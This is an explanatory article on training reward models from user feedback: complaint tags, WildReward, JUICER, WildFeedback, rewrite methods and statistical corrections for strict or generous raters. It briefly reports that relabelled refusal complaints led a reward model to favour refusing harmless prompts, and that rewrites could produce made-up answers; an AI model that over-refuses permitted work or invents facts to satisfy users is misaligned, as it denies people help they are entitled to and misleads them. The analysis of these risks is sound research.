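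In ChatGPT, a user who clicks thumbs-down can tap "Select an issue" and choose "Safety or Legal concern". OpenAI says its Model Quality team may review reported web domains and other content, and may apply filters so that ChatGPT doesn't rely on unreliable sources. Such a complaint can lead to a fix without any training. In *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on*, Anthropic asks users to report unhelpful answers with the thumbs-down button. According to Guideflow's *How to give negative feedback on a response in Claude.ai*, a third-party walkthrough, the button opens a drop-down list of issue types and a text field for describing what was unsatisfying.

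A list also limits which complaints a developer can count. HighLevel's list has a tag for answers that are too vague or incomplete but none for answers that are too long, so a developer reading the totals could conclude that answers should be longer. Neither Oracle's list nor HighLevel's has a tag for a correct answer that the user didn't want to hear, and few people would choose it anyway. The disappointed tenant is more likely to pick "Inaccurate", and her complaint then looks the same as a report of a real error until someone checks the answer.

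### Reasons in the conversation itself

Many users never open the dialogue box but tell the assistant what is wrong in their next message. Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied this naturally occurring feedback in a 2024 paper. One of the researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models. Of the 223 that remained after offensive and non-English conversations were removed, 77 contained feedback. The study sorted the 101 cases of feedback into five types: rephrasing the request (37), asking for clarification (24), pointing out an error and correcting it (18), pointing out an error without correcting it (13), and praise (9).

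Estimates of how common such feedback is depend on the definition, and three teams working with WildChat got very different figures. Peng and colleagues classified a message as neutral unless it contained strong evidence of a judgement, and found that 17% of follow-up messages were negative. Jin and colleagues also counted messages that merely refined the request, which came to 36% of follow-ups. Liu and colleagues included requests for clarification and found feedback in 30 of 34 second messages. The strict definition is safer for labelling answers as bad, but the broad ones may be more useful for learning what users failed to get the first time.

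A million conversations are too many to read by hand, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, look for feedback. On the conversations they had read themselves, it reported 134 cases, of which 58 were correct, and it assigned only 38 of those to the right type. Most of its false alarms were debatable, such as a new question that could also be read as a request to clarify. The model needed the list of feedback types even when it only had to find feedback. When the researchers left the list out and asked for any sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, the model returned 693 passages, none of which matched the feedback they had found.

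Mixtral extracted 173,859 examples of feedback from the whole collection, with about 15 complaints for each instance of praise. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on some 8,400 answers that had drawn praise, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to the untrained model's in 78% of comparisons. Training on the same number of randomly chosen conversations gave 75%, so most of the gain came from training on any chat examples. When the researchers added complaints to the praised answers, using only the two types in which the user explicitly points out an error, the figure rose to 79%.

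### Sorting and correcting the labels

Peng and colleagues put much more work into cleaning the labels for WildReward, the reward model trained with the ordinal loss on four grades of satisfaction. They first had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, classify 10,000 follow-up messages. It labelled 82% as neutral, meaning that they expressed no judgement, and only 1% as positive. In a sample the researchers inspected, 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer, and the rest were relevant follow-up questions.

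For the full dataset, gpt-oss-120b sorted messages into explicit rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. Because praise was rare, the researchers also searched the neutral messages for hidden approval. They relabelled a neutral message as positive if it closely resembled a positive message within two turns of it. This added 12,310 examples to the positive group, making it 29% larger. They checked 20 cases, and 90% supported the rule. After discarding the remaining neutral messages, they had about 186,000 labelled examples.

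These figures imply that roughly 55,000 of the labels, or 29%, are positive, far more than the 1% in the first sample would suggest. The increase comes partly from discarding the neutral messages and partly from counting interested follow-up questions as approval. Some labels also reflect gpt-oss-120b's opinion rather than the user's, because the instructions allowed it to settle an unclear message by judging the assistant's answer, marking a good answer as positive engagement and a poor one as rejected.

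Peng and colleagues also found that users often complain when an assistant rightly refuses a dangerous request. They used gpt-oss-120b to classify, from the request and answer behind each complaint, whether the assistant had refused and, if so, whether the request was harmful. They corrected the label where the refusal was justified, which affected only about 572 examples, or 0.3% of the dataset.

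To measure the effect of the corrected labels, the researchers also trained the smaller version of WildReward, which has 4 billion parameters, without them. They tested both models on RM-Bench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. On prompts that an assistant should refuse, accuracy was 90.4% with the corrected labels and 28.5% without them. On harmless prompts, where the helpful answer should score higher, accuracy was 72.0% with the corrected labels and 97.0% without them.

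The corrections made the reward model much more favourable to refusals, including wrong ones. It also became better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, with the average of the two accuracies rising from 63% to 81%. But it preferred the wrong answer on 28% of harmless prompts, so an assistant trained on its scores could learn to refuse too much. Peng and colleagues did not test this, and the percentages describe only the reward model's choices. Since so few labels had a large effect in both directions, a developer who corrects complaints about justified refusals should test on harmless prompts too.

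Overall, WildReward compared well with reward models trained on preference pairs. On the hard level of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style and length, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7%, while the best of eight conventional models scored 62.8%. On the older RewardBench it scored 86.0%, well below the best model's 95.1%. Drawing the same amount of data from ten times as many users gave better results. When used to supply preference pairs during an assistant's training, WildReward beat a conventional reward model, ArmoRM, by 2.2 points on average.

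### Writing the answer the user wanted

Filtering improves the labels but still reduces a complaint to a grade. A complaint can also guide a rewrite of the answer, and the developer can then train the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this in JUICER, a system for improving a 3-billion-parameter chatbot.

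JUICER uses two helper models. A satisfaction classifier uses the chatbot's reply and the user's next message to predict a thumbs up or thumbs down for replies that nobody rated. A reply corrector takes each bad reply together with the complaint and generates 60 alternatives. The classifier selects the most promising one, or skips the case if it rates all 60 as bad. The chatbot then trains on the good replies and the corrections.

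Some complaints can't guide a rewrite. "You are talking nonsense!" shows that a reply was bad but not what the chatbot should have said instead. A user who objects to a change of topic and asks to go back to talking about fruit has nearly specified the right reply. To find usable complaints, JUICER compares each one with the chatbot's next message in the log. If the two are close in meaning, the chatbot was probably able to act on the complaint. About 62% of cases passed this filter.

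In conversations with crowdworkers, the share of good replies rose from 33.2% to 41.9%. Adding Director, a method that also trains the chatbot to avoid the bad replies, raised it to 45.5%. A smaller set of corrections written by people had achieved 39.4% on its own, so the machine-written corrections account for only part of the gain. In an automatic test, training the chatbot to produce the complaints themselves made it worse than no training at all.

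JUICER's data also came from crowdworkers who had to explain every bad reply. With these explanations, the satisfaction classifier's accuracy rose from about 75% to 95%. On 923 replies from a public chatbot whose users could choose whether to complain, the user's next message raised accuracy only from 57% to 60%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

An unrelated team, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, applied a similar idea to WildChat. They had GPT-4 look for nine signs of dissatisfaction:

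- general negative feedback
- a request for revision
- a factual error
- an unrealistic expectation
- no response to the assistant's questions
- a feeling that the assistant had ignored the request
- lower quality than before or than elsewhere
- insufficient detail
- the wrong style

GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in 13,582 of 148,715 conversations, most often requests for revision and complaints about factual errors. It then summarised what each user wanted, such as concise and direct answers, and wrote a new answer with that summary in its instructions. The new answer was then paired, as the preferred answer, with the one that had caused the complaint. The dataset contains 20,281 examples.

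Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, improved from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of win rates judged by a language model. But GPT-4 had written the preferred answers, and small models tend to improve when they train on a stronger model's writing. The researchers therefore also trained Phi 3 on GPT-4's answers to ordinary prompts, without user complaints, and it reached 32.5%. Another small model, Qwen 2, did slightly better without complaints, at 40.6% against 39.4%. Complaints helped Qwen 2 more when it wrote both answers in each pair itself. It then reached 42.6%, compared with 38.3% when GPT-4 ranked its answers without using complaints.

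Jin and colleagues tested the effect of the complaint more directly. They had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite its own unsatisfactory answers, once using the user's complaint and once from scratch, and trained a model on each set of rewrites. A language model, judging as the user might have, then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training, 46.3% after training on the rewrites from scratch, and 52.0% after training on those guided by complaints. The complaints account for 5.7 of the 19.5 points gained. On two standard benchmarks, they added only 0.5 and 1.2 points.

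Jin and colleagues discarded any of these rewrites that a reward model scored below the original answer, along with other low-quality examples. With these filters, training on complaints improved results by 23.4 points on the user-based test and 17.7 points on the standard ones, compared with only 2.5 and 3.3 points without them. A developer who hopes to replace an ordinary reward model with users' complaints may therefore still need a reward model to filter the training examples.

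The same method improved reasoning. Simulated users said which step seemed wrong in each of 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems, but not how to fix it. After training on the rewrites, Llama's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated complaints came from human annotations of each step, so they were much more reliable than an ordinary user's would be. The experiment also had no comparison with rewrites from scratch, so it is unclear how much the complaints contributed.

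### When the words of a complaint help

Liu and colleagues found a clear case in which using complaints did harm. They took 20,000 conversations in which users had complained and had GPT-4o-mini answer the original request again, with or without showing it the complaint. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models to give these new answers to the original requests. The table shows the models' scores on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, and WildBench, a set of longer and more complex ones.

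| Source of conversations | Model | MT-Bench, without → with complaint | WildBench, without → with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna-7B | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral-7B | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna-7B | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral-7B | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Complaints improved three of the four scores on MT-Bench and lowered all four on WildBench, in one case by 20 points.

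This is probably because the complaint helps shape the new answer but is missing from the prompt during training. When the user who asked for a pasta recipe adds that it should be vegan, the training example pairs the original request with a vegan recipe, so the model learns to add a condition that the next user may not want. Liu and colleagues suggest that inferring unstated wishes in this way matters most on WildBench, because its prompts already spell out what the user wants.

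Their comparisons of the answers support the same conclusion. When a reward model was given only the original request, it scored the answer guided by the complaint higher in 19% of LMSYS cases and 9% of WildChat cases. Even when it was also given the complaint, those figures rose to only 48% and 44%. GPT-4o-mini was much stronger than most of the models whose answers users had complained about, so its fresh answers may already have avoided many of the same faults.

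Complaints should therefore help most when they concern something the original request called for, or something anyone making that request would want. The other complaints made up roughly half of the total in the 2026 study by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend. A developer could use these by adding the missing condition to the prompt, so that the model learns to write a vegan recipe when someone asks for one.

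Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use complaints without labels, rewrites or a reward model. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The assistant answers YES but adds a sentence, and the user repeats that she wanted only one word. The researchers give the model the original prompt again, this time with the complaint included, and calculate how probable each word of its old answer would now be. (Strictly, they use tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Each word gets an advantage:

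advantage = log(probability with the complaint / probability without it)

Suppose the complaint lowers the probability of the first superfluous word from 0.60 to 0.03 and raises the probability of YES from 0.80 to 0.95. The superfluous word's advantage is log(0.03/0.60), or about −3, so training makes it less likely. The advantage of YES is log(0.95/0.80), or about +0.17, so training makes it more likely. A thumbs-down alone would have penalised both the correct YES and the superfluous words.

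The researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations from the WildFeedback collection. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and it improved on the other four measures too. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Two versions of another model, Olmo, changed little on most measures. The results are better than those of Liu and colleagues, but the two studies used different models and mostly different tests. The method can still teach the model one user's personal wishes, because the researchers use the complaint to calculate the advantages, but the model doesn't see it when it next answers such a prompt.

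### Turning complaints into a checklist

If many users object to the same fault, a developer can turn it into a criterion and check future answers against it. Complaints about cover letters might produce three criteria: the letter fits on a page, it invents no experience, and it responds to the job advertisement. A language model can check each one, and the share that an answer meets can serve as its reward. A letter that meets two of the three would score 0.67. The developer would probably want to weight invented experience more heavily than excess length, but users' complaints alone don't determine the weights.

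WildFeedback used checklists of this kind to evaluate answers, though not as a reward. It gave GPT-4 a checklist of what a user had wanted and asked it to compare two answers, one written with guidance about the user's wishes and one without. GPT-4 chose the guided answer in over 70% of cases when GPT-4 had written that answer, and in about 50% when a smaller model had. When it judged without the checklist, it often preferred the unguided answer. WildFeedback discarded the smaller models' pairs if GPT-4, using the checklist, didn't prefer the guided answer.

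The same summary guided both the writing and the judging, so a high score shows that the answer follows the summary but not that the summary is right. The judgements were also rather noisy, since GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 57% of cases and the experts agreed with each other in 63%.

Shi and colleagues grouped prompts and preferences into 70 clusters and took the ten most typical examples from each to keep unusual tastes out of their test set. They had 540 examples left after removing duplicates and nonsensical tasks. A developer could select criteria for a training checklist in a similar way, but would have to keep each criterion tied to its kind of task, because "give more detail" may be good advice for a legal question and bad advice for a text message.

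### When the reason is wrong

A user can sincerely report an error that isn't there. The tenant may insist on a deadline that she read on an outdated website. If a model rewrites its answer to satisfy her, the developer gets a training pair that ranks the false answer above the correct one. This is worse than a mistaken thumbs-down, because it also gives the model a false answer to imitate. JUICER's classifier could not reliably prevent this, since its training labels are people's reactions. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the reward of the user in the conversation, so it will favour a wrong answer if that user wants one.

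An independent check can remove many of the mistaken complaints. Suppose 70 of 100 complaints about accuracy are valid, and a checker is right 90% of the time. It will confirm 63 of the 70 valid complaints and 3 of the 30 mistaken ones, so about 95% of the complaints it confirms are valid. This works when someone can run or look up the thing in dispute, such as a spreadsheet formula or a deadline. It works less well when the checker is a language model that tends to make the same mistakes as the assistant, or when no authority can settle the question.

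Software can misclassify a complaint even when the user's reason is right. In the WildFeedback study, GPT-4's labels for dissatisfaction agreed with those of human experts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, which the researchers describe as similar to human performance. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini identified the exact type of feedback in only about half of messages. Two members of Liu's team labelled the same conversations by hand and reached a kappa of 0.60. At these error rates, a developer who handles each type of complaint differently will mishandle many of them. Newer models may do better, but the human disagreement suggests that some messages have no single correct label.

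Other complaints accurately describe what the user wants, but the developer should not provide it. Users in WildChat sometimes asked for explicit content or unrestricted answers. Shi and colleagues told the models that wrote the preferred answers to write safe ones, and removed some conversations with an automatic filter, but they acknowledge that these precautions are not foolproof. Their category of unrealistic expectations carries a similar risk. If a user demands that an assistant without internet access look up today's share price, an answer written to satisfy her might give a made-up price.

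When a complaint fails a check, it is usually safer to discard the label than to turn it into a positive one. The tenant may have chosen "Inaccurate" because the answer gave the deadline for England after she had said she lives in Scotland. A checker that verifies only the deadline would find it correct for England and reject her complaint, even though the answer was no use to her.

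## How can ratings from strict and generous users be compared?

Two people can think equally well of an answer and still rate it differently. One might give 90 out of 100 to anything that works, while the other rarely goes above 70. If a developer pairs answers that different users rated, or trains a classifier on all users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the reward will reflect these habits as well as the quality of the answers.

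A common way to describe a rater's habits uses two numbers:

score = slope × quality + offset + noise

Here, quality means how many points an answer is above or below the average answer, and score means how far its rating is above or below the average rating. The rater offset is how far above or below the average a rater scores answers of equal quality. The rater slope is how much the rater's scores change when quality changes. Noise is everything else that affects the score, such as a misreading or a bad mood.

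Suppose the average rating is 60. A student has a slope of 1 and an offset of +10, and an editor has a slope of 0.5 and an offset of −20. Ignoring noise, an answer 20 points better than average gets 90 from the student and 50 from the editor. An answer 10 points worse than average gets 60 from the student. Someone who compared the raw scores would rank the student's poor answer (60) above the editor's good one (50). Solving the formula for quality puts them in the right order:

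quality = (score − offset) / slope

The editor's 50 is 10 below the average rating, which gives (−10 + 20) / 0.5 = 20. The student's 60 equals the average, which gives (0 − 10) / 1 = −10. Dividing by the editor's slope of 0.5 also doubles the noise in her rating. If a rater's slope is close to zero, she gives nearly everything the same score, and no correction can recover what she thought of an answer.

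When one person chooses between two answers, her strictness or generosity doesn't affect the choice because it shifts her judgment of both equally. But most users see and rate one answer at a time.

### When strict users cluster

Differences in how strictly users rate distort the training signal when strict users cluster in one language or one kind of task. If strict and generous users asked about the same things in the same proportions, these differences would mostly average out.

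Suppose an assistant's answers are equally good in two languages, but users approve of 80% of them in one language and 60% in the other. A classifier trained without rater identities can predict these ratings better by giving every answer a lower score in the language with stricter users. On the log-odds scale, the scores differ by about one point (1.4 versus 0.4).

GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, removes this difference as long as all the answers are in the same language. But if a user writes in the stricter language and one of the assistant's four answers is in the other language, that answer might score 1.4 while the rest score 0.4. Training then makes it more probable, even if the user can't read it. An answer in the user's own language that was better by half a point would still score lower. Over many updates, the assistant learns to avoid the stricter language.

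An assistant can learn to avoid a task in the same way. If programmers rate more strictly than people who want advice, answers that contain code get lower scores. Someone who asks how to rename 400 files may then get instructions for renaming them by hand when a short script would have been better.

These effects can also spread beyond the conversations that caused them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company rewarded a playful style only when training a "Nerdy" personality, and a verbal tic from the rewarded answers then appeared outside that personality. That case didn't involve strict raters, but a penalty learned from one group's ratings could spread in the same way.

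### Subtracting each user's average

The simplest remedy is to subtract a user's average rating from each of her ratings. If the editor's ratings average 40 and she gives an answer 50, that rating counts as +10. Dividing the result by the standard deviation of her ratings also corrects, at least roughly, for how sharply her ratings rise with answer quality.

Subtracting a user's average rating changes how much each thumbs-up or thumbs-down counts. Suppose a thumbs-up scores 1, a thumbs-down scores 0, and a user has approved of one answer in ten. Her average is 0.1, so her thumbs-up counts as +0.9 and each thumbs-down as −0.1. That seems reasonable, since praise from someone who rarely gives it is more informative than another complaint. But if she has rated only one answer, the result is always zero, as it is for a prompt with a single rating.

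Subtracting the average also assumes that every user received equally good answers. A user who asks only difficult questions will have a low average even if she is no stricter than anyone else.

### Separating the rater from the answer

Recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, deal with this by estimating users and items together:

rating = overall average + user term + item term + noise

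Suppose ratings average 3.5 stars overall, and a film gets 3.4 from strict critics whose user terms average −0.5. The film's item term is 3.4 − 3.5 + 0.5 = +0.4, so it is better than average although its raw rating is slightly below average. The method works because thousands of people rate the same film, and each of them also rates other films.

An assistant usually writes each answer for one person, so the answer gets at most one rating. A user's low ratings could then always be due to poor answers, and a developer can't tell whether the user is strict. To separate the two, the developer has to let similar answers share an item term or use a reward model's score as the estimate of quality.

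Rasch models apply the same idea to categories instead of points. Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, developed them for school and intelligence tests, where the chance of a correct answer depends on the pupil's ability minus the difficulty of the question. The many-facet version adds a term for how severe each rater is. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use it on a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 annotators judged for hate speech, answering ten questions about each comment. The model is

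log(P(category k) / P(category k − 1)) = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for category k

A severe rater in this model needs more evidence before she calls a comment hateful. For a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, there is only one question and one threshold, so the formula reduces to

log-odds of a thumbs-up = quality of the answer − severity of the user

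If an answer has a quality of 1, a user with severity 0 approves of it 73% of the time, and a user with severity 1.5 approves 38% of the time.

The Rasch model doesn't give each rater a separate slope. It assumes that a given improvement in quality raises the log-odds of a higher rating by the same amount for everyone, which allows a fair comparison of answers that different people rated. If someone's ratings don't fit, the tradition that Sachdeva and Boudol follow treats the misfit as information about the rater or the questions and doesn't change the model. The slope-and-offset model would instead give that rater their own slope.

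Rasch models can also show that a rating scale doesn't work. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer the same ten questions about comments. On the question about violence, the models' answers agreed well (0.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the thresholds between answer categories were out of order, so a higher category didn't consistently require a more violent comment. The same check on star ratings could show whether users demand more of a four-star answer than of a three-star one.

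The experiment also matters to developers who use language models to label users' reactions, because models have offsets too. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful (a correlation of 0.52 with a general capability index). Replacing the labelling model with a newer one can therefore shift all the labels.

### A personal threshold for thumbs

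With thumbs, a rater's strictness becomes a threshold: how good an answer must be before she is as likely to approve as to disapprove. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, write this in a general form. Each rater has her own perception of an item and her own response function, which gives the probability of each score. They assume only that the function never falls as the perceived quantity rises. A convenient special case is

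P(thumbs-up) = σ(slope × (quality − threshold))

With a slope of 0.1, a strict user whose threshold is 20 points above the average answer gives an average answer a thumbs-up 12% of the time. A generous user whose threshold is 20 points below it does so 88% of the time. A thumbs-down from the generous user is therefore much stronger evidence of a bad answer than one from the strict user.

Developers can add a threshold t for each user to the classifier described earlier, so that it predicts σ(r − t) instead of σ(r). They fit each user's t during training, then drop it and use r as the reward. If a user has only ever clicked thumbs-down, raising her t always lowers the loss, so training can push t up without limit. Developers therefore need a way to hold her t near the average until she has rated more answers.

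Mishra and colleagues point out that researchers usually interpret differences between raters using models with an offset, or an offset and a slope, but that real judgements often violate these models significantly. Some raters use only the ends of a scale, and others cluster around one or two favourite scores. Mishra and colleagues propose two checks that don't assume a formula. The share of items that reference judges consider unsafe should increase with the rater's score, and the rater should tend to score unsafe items higher than safe ones. If a rater fails both checks, her ratings don't track what the reference judges measure, and shifting or stretching them won't help.

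### Anchor items

Personal thresholds alone don't solve the problem of a language whose users rate strictly. If those users write in no other language, raising all their thresholds by one point predicts their clicks exactly as well as lowering the score of every answer in that language by one point. If training also keeps each threshold near the average, it will favour lowering the scores, because that leaves the thresholds unchanged.

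Strict and generous users need to rate some of the same answers so that differences in strictness can be separated from differences in answer quality. Test designers call these shared answers anchor items. The hate speech collection has 70 comments with more than 200 annotations each, and they served as the foundation of its scale. Two annotators who share no other comments can still be compared through these 70.

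A single anchor may not be enough to align two scales. Sachdeva and Boudol built one scale from annotators' judgements and another from language models' judgements, then shifted one to match the other on the sentiment question. The questions about respect, insults and attacks had similar spacing on both scales, but those about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale. One anchor corrects a difference in offset, but detecting a difference in slope requires anchors of low, middling and high quality.

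It is hard to ask users of an assistant to rate anchors, the shared answers used to compare groups, because they came with their own questions. Someone who never asked how to prune a pear tree can't judge whether the answer would have helped her. A developer could give many users the same stored answer to a very common question, though translating it into another language may make it better or worse. Ratings from people who use the assistant in two languages can also link the two groups, if those people are equally strict in both. The most controlled option is to have annotators judge a sample of answers from each group under the same guidelines. Their judgements show how the answers differ in quality, and any gap in users' ratings that this doesn't explain is a difference in strictness.

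### How much to trust a few ratings

These remedies all require estimating a user's strictness from her ratings, which are usually few. If a user's first four ratings average 20 points below everyone else's for comparable answers, she may be strict, or she may have had four bad experiences. Adding 20 points to all her ratings would attribute the whole difference to strictness.

Shrinkage means pulling an estimate based on little data towards the average of the whole group. The correction is the observed difference multiplied by a weight:

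weight = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true offsets across users, a measure of how much users differ in strictness. V is the variance of the error in this user's estimated offset, and equals the noise variance of a single rating divided by the number of ratings.

Suppose τ² is 100 and the noise variance per rating is 400. For a user who rates 20 points below average, the corrections are:

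| Ratings | V | Weight | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.20 | 4.0 points |
| 4 | 100 | 0.50 | 10.0 points |
| 20 | 20 | 0.83 | 16.7 points |
| 100 | 4 | 0.96 | 19.2 points |

The best weight w minimizes the expected squared error. Noise contributes w²V to this error, and the uncorrected part of the user's real offset contributes (1 − w)²τ², so the total is smallest when w = τ² / (τ² + V). After four ratings, the expected squared error is 100 with either no correction or the full correction, and 50 with half the correction.

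Developers can't observe the true offsets, so they have to estimate τ². They can calculate the variance of the raw offsets across users and subtract the average V. If the raw offsets have a variance of 200 and noise accounts for 100 of it, the estimate is 100. If the result is negative, they set τ² to zero and treat all users the same, because the data show no real differences between them.

### A test on 1,394 raters

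In *PEBS* (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), Raj (2026) tested this kind of correction on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries talked with language models and scored the answers from 0 to 100. Raj trained a reward model on 26,876 pairs of answers pooled across participants. For each of 1,394 raters with at least six scores, Raj then fitted a straight line that converts the reward model's output into that person's score, and shrank its slope and offset separately towards the averages. The estimated variances, 115.7 for the offsets and about 552 for the noise, were close to those in the example above.

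Raj fitted each line on four-fifths of a rater's scores and predicted the rest. The root-mean-square error, which is roughly the size of a typical miss, was 25.52 points with one line for everybody, 23.73 with a separate line for each rater and no shrinkage, and 23.33 with shrinkage. Most of the 8.6% improvement came from treating raters individually, and shrinkage added the last 0.4 points. Even the best predictions were typically off by 23 points on a 100-point scale, so most of the error remained after accounting for each rater's habits.

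The improvement was smaller in harder tests. It was 7.6% when Raj predicted each rater's later scores from earlier ones, and 5.9% when he predicted the scores in a conversation from that rater's other conversations. So some of what looks like a rater's permanent strictness probably comes from the particular conversation, perhaps from its topic or the rater's mood that day. In the second test, a rival method that groups raters into learned types achieved an improvement of 8.1%.

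Each rater's predicted score is a linear function of the reward model's output, so the correction cannot change the order of two answers for the same rater if her slope is positive. The model picked the answer the rater preferred in 68.34% of pairs, both with and without individual correction. One rater's slope was slightly negative, but this did not affect the figure. The correction can change the order of answers rated by different people, as with the student and the editor, and the size of the gap between two answers.

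The size of the gap matters because the Bradley-Terry loss, used to train reward models on pairs, depends on it. The loss fell by 5.7% on average, but the median change was close to zero, so most of the improvement came from a minority of raters with unusual offsets. Raj also relabelled preference pairs with the corrected reward and trained new models on them with DPO. Accuracy on pairs from people outside the training data rose by 8.8 points for a Llama model and 12.9 points for a Mistral model. A correction that preserves each rater's order can't change which response wins in her pairs, so relabelling may itself account for some of this gain.

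When Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they had nothing to do with the answers, correcting offsets still improved predictions of users' ratings. If someone's scores have averaged 40, then 40 is a better guess than 60 for her next one, whatever the answer contains. Offsets alone accounted for a 7.5% improvement, and slopes added about one percentage point. Only the slopes needed a real reward, because a slope describes how a rater responds to quality. Most of the total improvement therefore comes from correcting for differences in how people use the scale, which doesn't make the reward model any better at judging answers.

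Raj also checked whether correcting by demographic group could replace correcting each rater individually. He compared the raters' slopes and offsets by age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. After he adjusted for the number of comparisons, only gender was still linked to offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. A developer who assumed that everyone in a region was equally strict would correct most of them wrongly. The result also suggests that strict users may not cluster by region or fluency as neatly as in the two-language example, so developers should check their own data for such clusters before correcting for them.

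It is uncertain how well the method would work on thumbs. Raj derived a formula that predicts the improvement from the variances and the number of ratings, and on four datasets with finely graded scores it was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points. On MultiPref, where annotators gave their preferences on a five-point scale, it predicted an improvement of 18.0%, but the actual improvement was 0.5%. Raj attributes the error to the method's assumption of bell-shaped variation, which such coarse ratings don't have, and thumbs are even coarser.

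The reward model also has to be sound. In a related test, Raj used five quality attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, in place of raters. When he trained only on coherence, the error more than doubled for two of the four base models. The reward models built from those two made predictions that hardly varied between answers.

### Too few ratings

In PRISM, correcting each rater's scores with their own line, with shrinkage, worked better than using a common line for everyone once a rater had given five scores. With about three scores it did worse, probably because three points are too few to fit a line and estimate its error. Without shrinkage, individual correction needed 20 scores per rater to match the common line. Raj recommends using the common line until a rater has given five scores.

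Users in Meta's study gave hearts to about 0.1% of answers. At that rate, the average user would read about 5,000 answers before giving five hearts, and most users of an assistant may never give that many. Correcting for each user's strictness therefore works mainly for people who rate often, who may be unusual in other ways too. It also requires a stable record of who rated what. Anthropic says it doesn't combine a rated conversation with the user's other conversations, which seems to rule out a personal offset for users of Claude.

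Shrinkage improved the predictions for 71.9% of PRISM's raters but worsened them for 28.1%. Someone who is far stricter than average but has rated only a few answers is hard to tell apart from someone with ordinary standards who happened to get poor answers, and shrinkage pulls both towards the average. If people from a minority group tend to have unusual standards and few ratings, shrinkage distorts their views the most. Raj recommends checking the effect on such raters separately where extreme views matter.

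A developer could pool users who share a language or a type of task and estimate one offset for all of them. Pooling provides plenty of ratings, but makes it even more important to know why the group's ratings are low.

### Strict users or worse answers?

A group's ratings may be low because its members received worse answers. According to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Lower-Quality Responses to Iranian Users* (2026), research at MIT found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 gave less accurate answers to people with weaker English, less formal education or homes outside the United States, notably in Iran. Those models are several generations old, but developers can't assume newer ones serve everyone equally well.

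Suppose users in one language rate answers 20 points lower than everyone else, and annotators working under common guidelines find that those answers really are 15 points worse. Only 5 points are due to strictness. If the developer subtracts each user's average, all 20 points disappear, and the ratings no longer show that the assistant is worse in that language. If the developer leaves the ratings alone, the 5 points due to strictness train the assistant to avoid that language. To correct for strictness alone, the developer needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the users' ratings.

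A reward model can't always measure answer quality well enough to show how strict users are. If it was trained on pooled ratings, it may already score answers too low in a language whose users rate strictly, which makes those users look less strict than they are. A reward model that handles the language poorly may instead give high scores to answers that are fluent but wrong. Users who rightly complain about those answers will then seem strict, because their ratings fall below the model's scores. Adjusting for each user's apparent strictness would discount the complaints that could have exposed the model's mistake.

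### Ratings that change from day to day

All these methods assume that a rater has a steady opinion, with some random variation around it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether many ratings express an opinion at all. They looked in PRISM for cases where the same person had rated nearly identical prompts and answers more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to an exchange consisting of "Hello" and a standard offer of help.

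Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical but the scores differed by 15 points or more. They judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real preference, usually because the content offered nothing to prefer. In another 14, the rater had apparently formed a view on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classified the cases by their own reading of the content and selected them because the scores differed, so the counts don't show how common each kind is.

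An annotator has to score every message on her list, even "Hello", but a user can choose not to rate one. Users' ratings may therefore express real opinions more often, although nobody in these studies tested that.

Shrinkage can deal with random inconsistency in a person's ratings. Suppose a rater's noise variance is 1,600 instead of 400. After four ratings, V is 400 instead of 100, so the weight is 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the correction for a 20-point difference is 4 points instead of 10. But adjusting the weight this way requires estimating each person's noise variance, which takes more ratings. Raj used one noise variance for everyone.

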